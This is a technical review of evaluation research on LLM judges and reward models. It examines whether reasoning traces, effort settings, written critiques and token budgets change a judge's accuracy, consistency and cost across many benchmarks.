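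Their examples suggest why. On the factorial item described earlier, reasoning helped because the judge could use Legendre's formula to derive the right count from the question itself. On a question about why Mars looks red, one answer named iron oxide and the other copper oxide. The judge picked the right one in both modes, so reasoning used more compute without improving the verdict. On the medical item about the tuning fork, the judge was right without reasoning but wrong with it, because its reasoning brought in considerations that had little to do with the question. A judge that doesn't know a fact will seldom find it by writing more, and the extra text gives it more chances to settle on a wrong answer. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often each kind occurs.

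### More consistent verdicts

Reasoning also makes some judges more consistent. When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the answers on a sample of RewardBench items, Qwen3-4B chose the same answer 83.4% of the time with reasoning off and 91.3% with it on. When another model padded the worse answer, consistency was 73.9% with reasoning off and 83.5% with it on.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced a consistency test called Sage. For each of 650 questions, the judge compares six answers in all 15 pairings and in both orders. Sage measures the share of pairs on which swapping the order changes the verdict, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whichever answer is shown first, scores 2 on the second measure, because both verdicts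 on one of the pairs would have to flip.

Sage's reasoning experiment varied the effort setting of one model, gpt-oss-120b, but did not switch reasoning off. More effort made the model's judgments slightly more consistent. Having a judge write its own criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair improved consistency more, reducing the first measure of inconsistency by 16.1% and the second by 11.0%.

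These gains in consistency may not make the judge more accurate. Across thirteen models, those with worse scores on Sage also made more errors on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. But this correlation compares strong models with weak ones, so it doesn't show whether one model becomes more accurate when it becomes more consistent.

### Ten tokens or 8,192

The largest of these comparisons was less favourable to reasoning. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 judges with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families. The judges marked answers from two "student" models, Qwen2.5-32B and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which was also one of the judges. Each student answered 32,412 questions from eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge marked all 64,824 answers as correct or incorrect,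 and a program produced the reference labels by comparing each student's final answer with the official one.

In the short setting, the judge had 10 tokens, enough for one word. In the long setting, it had up to 8,192 and wrote an explanation before its verdict. Thirteen judges ran in both settings. The other three always write a reasoning trace and would have used up the 10 tokens before reaching a verdict. Only the five Qwen3 models switched a reasoning trace on and off. The other eight that ran in both settings followed a prompt that asked for an explanation.

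The effect on overall accuracy varied widely. Llama-3.2-1B rose from 43.2% to 65.5%, while Phi-4 fell from 89.6% to 87.2% and Llama-3.1-8B from 86.8% to 83.7%. The students were right about 68% of the time, so a judge that marked everything as correct would have beaten Llama-3.2-1B in either setting.

Laddha and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the subject. In mathematics, the one-word verdict was more accurate for 8 of the 13 judges, and in general reasoning, the long setting was more accurate for 8 of 13. If each judge's result were a coin toss, at least 8 of the 13 would favor a given setting 29% of the time, so these counts are weak evidence for a rule about subjects. The differences for individual judges are much firmer because each rests on thousands of verdicts.

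The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the five Qwen3 judges moved from the short setting to the long one. The subject columns weight each benchmark equally, and the last column weights each verdict equally.

| Judge | Mathematics | Science | General reasoning | All verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +11.1 | −4.5 | +8.1 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +2.5 | +0.6 | +3.0 | +1.9 |
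| Qwen3-4B | −2.6 | +4.4 | +11.6 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −2.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | −2.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 | −1.6 |

In mathematics, the effect of writing more depended on how accurate the judge already was. All eight judges that averaged above 94% with one-word answers became less accurate when they wrote more, and the five that averaged below 90% became more accurate. When a judge is nearly always right, most of the verdicts that writing more could change are already correct.

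Switching reasoning on could lower or raise a judge's score substantially. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 96.0% to 85.5% when it wrote out its reasoning. Laddha and colleagues report that most of the new errors were on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. The judge followed the steps in these solutions and accepted the conclusion. On WinoGrande, which asks which of two things an ambiguous pronoun refers to, Qwen3-4B rose from 71.4% to 94.6% with reasoning on.

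Laddha and colleagues attribute the WinoGrande gain to the difficulty of working out what a pronoun refers to, but the judge had the correct option in its prompt and only needed to check whether the student had chosen it. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 85.9% and Phi-4 scored 93.9% with one-word answers, so Qwen3-4B's low starting score looks more like trouble with the short prompt than a need to reason about pronouns. With reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 91.6% to 75.5% on the same benchmark.

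Errors in the labels may also obscure some of the effect of reasoning. On HellaSwag, where the student picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, nine combinations of judge and setting scored between 79.2% and 79.8%, and none scored higher. The judge has to compare the student's option with the official one, which should not be hard enough for the best judges all to fail on a fifth of the items. The program may have misread some of the students' choices, since the prompt for these questions did not fix a format for the final answer. If so, a judge could be right nearly every time and still score only about 80%, leaving no room for reasoning to improve its score. The strongest judges shared most of their errors, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

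### Why the results on mathematics differ

Zhang and colleagues found some of the largest benefits of reasoning in mathematics. Laddha and colleagues, who gave their judges a different task, found that most did better in mathematics without reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues gave the judge a problem and two answers but no reference solution, so to choose well it often had to work out for itself which answer was right. Laddha and colleagues gave the judge the official answer, or a full worked solution where the benchmark had one. Both of their prompts told the judge to look only at the student's final answer, and the program that set the labels also checked only that answer. In the cable bill example, such a judge could compare the official answer of $34 with the student's $42 and mark the solution wrong without calculating the price of the bundle. Reasoning through the problem again adds little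 to that comparison and may lead the judge to adopt the student's mistake.

The results with reference answers on RewardBench support this explanation. On mathematics and code, Qwen3-4B gained 19 points from reasoning and 8.6 points from having Claude's answer in the prompt instead. Jayarao and colleagues did not test the two together, which would show how much reasoning adds once the judge has an answer to compare with. Laddha and colleagues did not test their judges without the official answers.

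The two studies also start from different baselines. With reasoning off, the judges in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could write a short explanation, while the short setting in the other study allowed only one word. That study's long setting changed the prompt as well as the length limit. Its Qwen3 judges also gave their most likely reply in the short setting but sampled at a temperature of 0.6 in the long one, so chance may have altered some verdicts.

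Even within mathematics, most of the loss came from GSM-Plus, a benchmark of altered school problems. It supplies nearly a third of all the verdicts and accounts for about 2.2 of the 2.4 points that Phi-4 lost overall. On MATH, which has much harder competition problems, Phi-4 lost 0.2 points and the three largest Qwen3 judges lost about one point or less. If reasoning harmed mathematical judgement in general, the loss should be less concentrated in GSM-Plus. Rounding might explain part of the loss. The program treats two numbers as equal only if they agree to about one part in a billion, so a judge that accepted 3.33 for 10/3 after reasoning would be marked wrong.

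### Personas, debates and another kind of score

Laddha and colleagues also put six personas, such as a strict reviewer or a lenient teacher, into the prompts of five judges. Phi-4-mini's accuracy varied by 1.1 points between personas with one-word verdicts and by 11.7 points in the long setting. There, the strict persona lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%, largely because the judge rejected more correct answers. For two of the five judges, however, the variation shrank when they wrote more. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 10.5 to 6.2 points. Letting judges read and criticise each other's explanations did not help either. Three copies of Qwen3-4B reached 87.0% this way, against 87.8% for one copy alone.

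Reasoning looked more useful when the judges rated whole conversations, though this comparison was between two models, not one model with reasoning switched on and off. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 with further training, had a correlation of 0.57 with the scores that two much larger models gave to MT-Bench conversations, compared with 0.22 for Phi-4. On summaries rated by people, Phi-4 had the higher correlation, at 0.52 compared with 0.48 for Phi-4-Reasoning. The reasoning trace, or the further training, may have made the judge's scores more like those of other large models without making them more like human scores.

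### Choosing when to reason

If reasoning corrects some verdicts and spoils others, a system could save money by using it only where it is likely to correct one. Zhang and colleagues built a router, a small neural network that switches reasoning on or off based on a numerical summary of the question and the two answers. They had each judge grade about 40,000 training pairs in both modes, recorded which verdicts were right and how many tokens each took, and trained the router to maximize correct verdicts while keeping the average cost within a budget. Their full method, called RACER, gives extra weight to training pairs on which the router does badly, in case later questions are harder. It can also give extra weight to expensive pairs to guard against overspending. With a budget of four times the cost of never reasoning, the 8B judge reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 87.9% when it reasoned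 every time at over six times the cost. The 4B judge came close to its accuracy with constant reasoning (85.8% against 86.5%), but the 1.7B judge fell well short (72.2% against 78.4%) because its reasoning traces were so long that the budget covered few of them. A simpler method, asking the judge whether it needed to reason, failed because all three judges answered yes more than 99% of the time.

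## Giving a judge more room to reason

Switching reasoning on helps many judges, particularly in mathematics and code. To find out how much reasoning is worthwhile, researchers can run one judge on the same items at several levels of reasoning effort, such as low, medium and high.

*PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) tested a judge at different levels of reasoning effort on 630 pairs of answers to questions about video collections, each about 100 hours long. The worse answer in each pair has more serious errors about details that can only be seen in the video, such as a colour or gesture. No judge can process 100 hours at once, so a search program first picks out 128 frames that seem relevant to the question. At minimal effort, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, wrote 364 tokens per pair and was right 51.7% of the time, little better than guessing. At low effort, it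 wrote 1,035 tokens and was right 59.2% of the time. Medium effort (1,447 tokens) and high effort (1,948 tokens) raised accuracy only slightly more, to 59.5% and 59.7%.

The judge got 47 more of the 630 pairs right at low effort than at minimal effort, a larger gain than chance would plausibly produce. It got only three more right at high effort than at low, which is no evidence of a gain, but 630 pairs are too few to rule out a modest one. If a fifth of the verdicts changed between low and high effort, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy would run from about −3 to +4 percentage points.

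The plateau may be partly because reasoning cannot supply a frame the judge never received. Islam and Song examined 100 pairs that the four strongest judges got wrong and found that in about 76, either the search had missed the evidence or the sampled frames had missed the deciding moment. Missing evidence can't explain all of Flash-Lite's errors, though. Flash-Lite's accuracy was only 63.9% even when the search covered just the two segments that held the evidence, while the stronger Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 75.4% searching the full collection. Flash-Lite also reversed about half of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

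Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, found that one judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was no more accurate with about four times as much reasoning. The judges had a correct solution in the prompt when they marked proofs of olympiad problems, and human experts had already decided which proofs passed. At its default setting, Gemini used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof and agreed with the experts on 84.0% of 200 proofs. At high effort, it used about 10,400 tokens per proof and again agreed on 84.0%, while the total cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61. Ten of its decisions changed between the two settings. Since the total agreement stayed the same, five must have changed from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, which puts the 95% interval on the gain at about ±3 points.

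On a separate sample of 200 proofs, the open model GPT-OSS-120B rose from 72% agreement at minimal effort to 84% at its highest setting. Failing every proof would have produced about 68.5% agreement, so the judge did only slightly better than that at minimal effort. Grayzel concludes that the value of reasoning effort depends on the model. It may depend just as much on the starting point, because Gemini's lower setting already gave it 2,400 tokens, while GPT-OSS started from the bottom of its scale. The results cover only the two ends of that scale, so almost all of the gain could have come from the first step up.

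### Strong judges that were already reasoning

The same difficulty affects the finding that stronger judges gain less. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges of computer-use agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by clicking and typing. The judge reads the agent's written thoughts and actions, looks at its last five screenshots and decides whether the agent completed the task. People had labelled 1,019 of the agents' runs as successes or failures.

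Sun and colleagues compared four judges at two settings, and all four did better with more reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B rose 2.8 points from 77.1%, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B rose 0.9 points from 85.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose 0.6 points from 87.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose 0.4 points from 89.5%, or about four runs out of 1,019. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning makes up for the weaknesses of weak judges and does little for the best ones.

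But the two Qwen judges went from no reasoning to some, while the two Claude judges went from a very high reasoning setting to the maximum. Any judge, weak or strong, might gain a good deal from its first thousand tokens of reasoning and almost nothing from its last thousand. To separate the effect of a judge's strength from that of its starting point, researchers would have to run weak and strong judges over the same range of reasoning effort.

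GPT-5.5, one of the most accurate judges in the test, kept rising with more effort. It scored 89.0% at medium effort, 89.5% at high and 90.4% at extra high, with the larger gain in the second step. The total gain of 1.4 points amounts to 14 runs. When Sun and colleagues reran judges on identical input with random sampling, 6% to 9% of the verdicts changed. If 6% of GPT-5.5's verdicts changed between medium and extra high, the standard error would be about 0.8 points, and the gain would fall just short of statistical significance. Three equally good settings would also come out in rising order one time in six by chance.

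### A prompt that needed the room

Among judges whose prompt stayed the same, the largest gain from more reasoning effort was on a medical task. AI scribes draft doctors' notes from consultation transcripts, and their most common error is omission. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed one fact from each of a set of correct notes and had a judge score both versions against the transcript. They measured the share of pairs in which the judge gave the incomplete note the lower score, counting a tie as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

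They tried four prompts on 131 such pairs from 47 consultations, using the same GPT-family model each time.

| Prompt | No reasoning | High effort | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to score accuracy and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 | 0.101 (0.048 to 0.153) |
| The same, plus a list of the transcript's facts | 0.634 | 0.699 | 0.065 (−0.016 to 0.145) |
| Handwritten, with eight worked examples | 0.635 | 0.649 | 0.013 (−0.047 to 0.071) |
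| Written by an automatic prompt optimiser | 0.546 | 0.669 | 0.123 (0.059 to 0.189) |

The optimiser's prompt gained the most, possibly because it required the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. A consultation can yield dozens of facts, and the judge's whole reply was limited to 1,024 tokens with no reasoning, compared with 12,000 at high effort. Because the limit rose with the effort, the gain may come as much from having space to write out the checks as from the reasoning itself.

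More reasoning also made the judge useful on single notes, where it has no correct version to compare with. Without reasoning, it flagged 10.3% of the notes with an omission and 9.6% of the complete ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two. With high effort, a majority of three runs flagged 32.1% of the notes with an omission and 2.1% of the complete ones. The optimiser had searched for prompts with the judge's reasoning switched off, so it scored its best candidate when the judge could not follow the instructions. A team that compares prompts at low effort to save money could easily discard the one that would work best at high effort.

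Even with more reasoning effort, all four prompts stayed close to chance when the note mentioned the removed fact a second time under another heading. Fox and colleagues also built a system that first extracted the facts from the transcript and then had the judge mark each one as present or absent. It reached 0.786 with no reasoning, well above any of the four prompts at high effort. The prompt that gave the judge a list of facts but asked for one overall score reached only 0.699.

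### Testing the plateau

An older study, *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025), provides the clearest case of a gain that kept growing as effort increased. It compared reasoning and non-reasoning models as judges of translations and summaries, and ran OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of effort. The table lists its results with those of the other experiments that tried three or more levels. The o3-mini figures are correlations with human ratings, and the rest are percentages of correct verdicts or correctly ordered pairs.

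| Judge and task | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, long video | 51.7% | 59.2% | 59.5% | 59.7% | |
| GPT-family judge, omissions, plain prompt | 57.0% | | 64.1% | 67.0% | |
| GPT-5.5, computer use | | | 89.0% | 89.5% | 90.4% |
| o3-mini, English–German translation | | 0.471 | 0.517 | 0.577 | |
| o3-mini, news summaries | | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.337 | |

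The two judges that started with little or no reasoning both gained most from the first step, which is consistent with a plateau. The video judge then stopped improving. The medical judge may still have been improving at high effort, although its medium result comes from a single run. On summaries, o3-mini had already reached a plateau at low effort. On English–German translation, it gained more from the second step than from the first, as it did on Chinese–English translation (0.491, 0.505 and 0.568).

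The gains in translation scoring were limited. For Hebrew–English, agreement with human scores barely changed (0.413, 0.404 and 0.421 at low, medium and high effort). When Larionov and colleagues used the scores to decide which of two translation systems was better overall, accuracy was 92.8% at low and medium effort and 92.0% at high. More reasoning brought the scores of individual translations closer to human ones but did not improve the ranking of systems, presumably because errors in individual scores largely cancel out over many translations.

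Extra reasoning may help only while the judge still has useful checks to make and the evidence to make them. This would explain most of these results. Under the translation prompt, the judge had to find every error, classify it and rate its severity, so a longer search could find more errors. The judge had no such list of checks for summaries, which it scored on broad qualities such as coherence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2,400 tokens may have been enough to compare a proof with the correct solution. The handwritten medical prompt fits this explanation less well, because high effort barely improved its results even though many omissions remained to be found.

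### Long rationales on difficult items

Comparing the accuracy of longer and shorter rationales from a single run costs less than running a judge at several levels, but hard items can distort the comparison, as in the earlier example of easy and hard pairs. This is partly because a judge's opinion of an item affects how much it writes.

Larionov and colleagues found that the length of o3-mini's reasoning correlated negatively with the score it gave a translation, at −0.474 with high reasoning effort and −0.346 with low effort. The model therefore tended to write more about translations it rated as poor. Smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output showed a weaker version of the pattern, and DeepSeek-R1 itself showed almost none. A judge that has to list errors will write more when it finds more of them. If flawed translations are also harder to judge correctly, the judge will make more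 mistakes in the same cases where it writes more.

In an invented example, a judge decides whether each of 200 translations is acceptable, first at low effort and then at high effort. Half the translations are clean and half have subtle flaws.

| Translations | Tokens at low effort | Chance of being right | Tokens at high effort | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clean | 300 | 94% | 500 | 96% |
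| 100 flawed | 900 | 66% | 2,000 | 74% |

High effort gives every translation a better chance of a correct verdict and raises overall accuracy from 80% to 85%. Within the high-effort run alone, though, verdicts with short rationales are right 96% of the time and those with long ones 74%, a correlation of −0.31 between length and correctness. Shortening the long rationales in response would most reduce accuracy on the flawed translations, which gained the most from the extra length.

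On summaries, o3-mini's scores at high effort were slightly closer to human scores when its reasoning was longer (a correlation of −0.156 between length and error). Larionov and colleagues take correlations like this as support for the idea that more reasoning reduces error. But in their tests, agreement with human ratings of summaries was almost the same at low effort as at high. The summaries that drew long reasoning may simply have been easier to score, for instance because their faults were obvious.

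### Asking for a length and getting it

Even an experiment that varies the length of rationales on the same items can mislead if the judge does not write the amount requested. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B a reasoning budget in the prompt for mathematics problems. With a budget of 256 tokens, the model typically used 433 and exceeded the budget on 82.5% of the problems. With a budget of 1,024, it typically used 735. The second budget was four times the first, but the model used only 1.7 times as many tokens. Accuracy hardly differed between the budgets, which is unsurprising if the model was doing nearly the same thing under both. Verma did not test judges, but a judge given a word limit in its prompt could miss it in the same way.

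Effort levels have a similar problem, because their names do not correspond to fixed numbers of tokens. Flash-Lite at high effort used fewer tokens on a video pair (1,948) than Gemini 3.1 Pro used on a proof at its default setting (about 2,400). A finding that high effort doesn't help is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tokens the judge wrote.

A hard limit does hold, but it can cut the judge off before it reaches a verdict. Verma found that Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on and a limit of 256 tokens for the whole reply, used all 256 on reasoning, gave no answer and scored 8.4%. Verma recommends reporting the limit, the actual distribution of lengths, the share of replies that reached the limit and the conditions under which the software stops the model. For judges, the share of items with no verdict matters too. In the computer-use test, Qwen3-VL-8B appeared to gain 4.6 points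 from reasoning (77.1% to 81.7%), but with reasoning on, it left about 6% of the agents' runs unscored. On the runs it scored in both settings, the gain was the 2.8 points given earlier.

Developers can also train a model to keep its reasoning short. Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, did this with decision models, which choose among fixed options and state a probability for each. Their test, DecisionPivot, is close to judging with a rubric: the model applies a written policy to a case and decides, for example, whether to approve a request. The cases come in pairs that differ in one decisive detail, and the model gets credit only if it decides both correctly. During training, the reward for a piece of reasoning was

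reward = S(after) − S(before) − 0.0001 × max(0, tokens − B)

where S measures how good the model's probabilities are before and after it reasons, and B is a token budget. Reasoning that runs 1,000 tokens over the budget loses 0.1 from its reward, however helpful it was.

A budget of 512 tokens roughly halved the length of the 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning and lowered its score on DecisionPivot from 60.4% to 52.9%. Budgets of 2,048 and 3,072 tokens gave 59.2% and 59.9%, and training with no length penalty gave 61.7%, so most of the benefit again came well before the longest setting. On a broader set of questions, none of these choices changed accuracy by more than 0.6 points, so a developer who checked only that set would have missed the harm from the shortest budget.

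The 9-billion-parameter model became more accurate as its reasoning became shorter. Before this training, it failed to finish reasoning within 4,096 tokens on 54% of DecisionPivot cases, often because it was repeating itself. A budget of 2,048 tokens raised its score from 53.3% to 61.1%, mainly by getting it to finish.

Zhuang and colleagues also grouped the cases by how long each model had reasoned about them before the training. With the 2,048-token budget, both models did worse on the cases where they had previously reasoned longest. The smaller model gained 2.5 points on cases where it had used fewer than 512 tokens but lost 5.9 points where it had used 2,048 to 4,095. The larger model lost 5.8 points in that longer range, despite its better overall score. These losses may not be entirely due to shorter reasoning, because the training changed more than the length of the reasoning.

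## Written critiques against single scores at equal computing cost

In the experiments above, the judges that wrote more also used more computation. Even if a rationale improves a verdict, using the same amount of computation for several short critiques, or for a larger judge that writes no rationale, might improve it more.

### How the two kinds of judge learn to score

A scalar reward model learns from pairs of answers to a question x, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). It gives each answer a number r, and training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from two statisticians who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952:

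loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The σ term is the same probability as the earlier expression in exp(r₁) and exp(r₂). If the model scores the preferred answer 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, then σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Swapping the scores gives σ(−1) = 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score for a question doesn't change it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, give the example of a score of −14.5, which is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same question.

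A judge of mathematics can be trained without pairs of solutions, because each solution is right or wrong. The scalar judge that Zhang and colleagues trained for *Generative Verifiers* outputs a number r between 0 and 1. Its loss is −log r for a correct solution and −log(1 − r) for an incorrect one. It gave Tim's wrong cable bill a score of 0.999, which would have produced a loss of 6.9 in training.

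Their generative judge, whose score is the probability of "Yes", learns by ordinary next-word prediction from texts that end with the correct "Yes" or "No". If it writes K rationales first, its score is

score = (1/K) Σ p(Yes | x, y, vₖ)

Other generative judges write the score out as text. DeepSeek-GRM, from Liu and colleagues' *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, writes a critique and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. A program extracts the scores and adds up each answer's scores across several critiques. With 32 critiques, the totals range from 32 to 320, a much finer scale than 1 to 10.

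### The early case for critiques

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) adds written critiques to a scalar model. The judge writes a critique of an answer, and an extra output layer uses the question, answer and critique to produce a score. For training, a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, picked the better answer in each pair and wrote a critique of both. The judge learned to write similar critiques, wrote its own for the same answers, and then learned to score using those. On RewardBench, it beat an ordinary scalar model built on the same base by 4.65 points with Llama-3-8B and 5.84 points with Llama-3-70B.

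Both judges learned from the 405B model's choices, but only one also learned from its reasons, so they differed in more than whether they wrote critiques. The gain also disappeared when the 8B judge learned to score from the larger model's critiques instead of its own. Its accuracy fell by 5.60 points, to about a point below the plain scalar model. Averaging up to 16 critiques helped only in the reasoning category, by at most 0.70 points, and only for answers of one or two sentences.

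Critiques can also make a reward model less accurate. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) tested reward models with critiques from another model. A reward model built on LLaMA-7B scored 54.5% on RewardBench's reasoning category without critiques, 75.0% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo and 43.1% with critiques from the small LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. But a larger reward model gained two points with critiques from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat.

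Zhang and colleagues tested their generative verifiers by "best-of-N", in which a language model writes N solutions to a problem, the judge scores each one, and the highest-scoring solution becomes the answer. The judge that output only "Yes" or "No" did about as well as the scalar judge or slightly better, so most of the improvement over the scalar judge came with the rationales. On school arithmetic, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of problems without a judge and 93.4% with a generative verifier, but a scalar judge would also have produced part of that gain.

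The judge with rationales had its most striking advantage over the scalar judge on competition problems, which were harder than any in the judges' training. There it needed only about five solutions to do as well as the scalar judge did with 32, or 6.4 times fewer. But it wrote 32 rationales for each solution. If a rationale is about as long as a solution, the judge with rationales required 165 texts (5 solutions and 160 rationales), about five times as much writing as the 32 solutions used with the scalar judge, which needed only a quick pass over each.

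### Critiques and solutions on one budget

In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of accounting. They compared written verification with majority voting, in which a model solves a problem many times and its most common answer is selected without a judge. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the solutions, and a version of the same model that they had trained on critiques from GPT-4o wrote the verifications. They tested both methods on 128 high-school competition problems from the MATH dataset.

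With equal numbers of solutions, verification won. Given 32 critiques per solution, it matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. Singhi and colleagues then counted the critiques as well. If S is the number of solutions, V the number of critiques per solution and λ the length of a critique relative to a solution, the cost is

C = S(1 + λV)

where one unit is the cost of writing one solution. They allowed 1,024 tokens for a solution and 2,048 for a critique, so λ = 2.

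With a budget of 128 units for one problem, about 131,000 tokens at those limits, voting can use 128 solutions, roughly the point at which more solutions stopped helping. A solution with 32 critiques uses 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units, so the same budget covers only one solution and leaves the judge no choice to make. A solution with four critiques uses 9 units, so the budget covers 14 solutions.

Verification needed 8 times as much computation as voting to reach the same success rate. On this problem, that would be 1,024 units, enough for 15 solutions with 32 critiques each or 60 solutions with 8 critiques each. To beat the best result from voting by 3.8%, verification needed 128 times as much computation. That amount is close to the largest setting in the experiment, 256 solutions with 32 critiques each, which uses 256 × 65 = 16,640 units. On 128 problems, a gain of 3.8% is at most five problems.

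The pattern held for other models and subjects, though the multiples varied a good deal. In the table, "trained" means the verifier had learned from GPT-4o's critiques, and "prompted" means it had not. AIME is a harder mathematics contest, and GPQA consists of science questions.

| Model and test | Computation needed to match voting | Best gain over voting | Computation for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
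| Llama-3.1-8B, trained, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained, AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly 100% | 256× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted, GPQA | | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Verification helped most on hard problems. Voting fails whenever the most common answer is wrong, however many solutions the model writes. A good verifier can still pick out a correct solution that appears only once or twice. This probably explains the near doubling on AIME 2024, although that contest has only 30 problems. The trained verifier matched the prompted one's results with up to 16 times less computation.

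Singhi and colleagues also found that the best number of solutions grew with the computing budget C as C^0.57, and the best number of critiques per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, it would therefore be best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

These results concern how to get a right answer with the least computation, which is a different task from judging existing answers. Voting works only when answers can be counted as the same, such as two solutions that end in $34, so it can't help a judge choose between two essays. The study also didn't include scalar judges, which could score all 128 solutions with little more computation than it takes to read them.

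### One long rationale or several short ones

When the answers are fixed, the closest equivalent of this test would compare two ways for one judge to use the same number of tokens. With 2,000 tokens, for example, the judge could write one rationale of that length, or write ten 200-token critiques and average their scores. Nobody seems to have published that comparison with the same judge and items. Replacing the short critiques with bare verdicts would not help, because the judge's score distribution from a single pass already gives the average of any number of bare verdicts.

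Averaging reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose a judge that writes one short critique is right 80% of the time on 80 of 100 items and 30% of the time on the other 20, so its overall accuracy is 70%. A majority vote over five critiques is right 94.2% of the time on the first group and 16.3% on the second, which raises overall accuracy to 78.6%. With many more votes, accuracy settles at about 80%, because the majority is almost always wrong on the last 20 items. A long rationale could do better if it got some of those 20 right, for example by working out a calculation that a short critique skips. It could do worse if the judge made an early mistake and built on it.

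DeepSeek-GRM provides the best evidence on the value of many critiques. Liu and colleagues trained it and several competing models from the same base, Gemma-2-27B, with compatible data. The table shows accuracy in per cent on three benchmarks: RewardBench, PPE (split into one half labelled by human preferences and another by checkable answers), and RMB.

| Judge | RewardBench | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
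|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Critique, then scalar score | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one critique | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 critiques | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 critiques, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

Written critiques did slightly better than single scores on average, but there were large differences in both directions. The scalar judge was 11 points behind on RMB but nearly 7 points ahead on checkable answers, where even 32 critiques barely narrowed the gap. This is surprising because reasoning produced large gains on mathematics and code in other experiments. A critique that grades an answer against a list of criteria may not involve solving the problem.

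Liu and colleagues report that going from one critique to 32 raised the average score by 3.1 points, from 67.9 to 71.0. The 67.9 is for a critique written with some randomness in word choice, which the judge needs to produce different critiques. A single critique written without that randomness scored 69.9, and compared with that, eight critiques add only 0.7 points and 32 add 1.1. The filter in the last row, a scalar model that Liu and colleagues trained to recognise sound critiques, added more than that. The judge counts only the half of the critiques that this model rates highest, so the most accurate system relied on a scalar score to decide which critiques to use.

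Another test by Liu and colleagues comes fairly close to the missing comparison. DeepSeek-GRM normally writes a set of principles for the question before its critique, and one critique with principles scored 69.9. Without principles, one critique scored 67.5 and eight together scored 68.0. The eight shorter texts were less accurate than the one longer text and probably took more computation in total, although the paper gives no token counts for this test. Longer writing was not always more accurate, however. On 300 RewardBench items, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which writes much more, did worse than a 236-billion-parameter judge trained to write principles and critiques. R1 had no such training.

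### A hundredfold difference in time

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA compared a judge that generates a single token with one that reasons first. Both judges read an answer and a principle, such as clarity or accuracy of information, and decide whether the answer satisfies it. The score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". Another model extracted the training data, about 33,000 such judgements, from people's written comments on answers. The one-token judge took less than 0.1 seconds per task, and the reasoning judge took more than 10 seconds.

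The extra time raised accuracy on two benchmarks where correctness matters most, from 83.6% to 86.2% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small errors despite differences in style, and from 76.3% to 81.4% on JudgeBench. But accuracy fell from 91.6% to 83.8% on PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs on which three human annotators agreed.

| Test | One token | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
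| RM-Bench, chat | 85.3 | 80.4 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 81.9 | 92.0 |
| RM-Bench, code | 70.4 | 77.0 |
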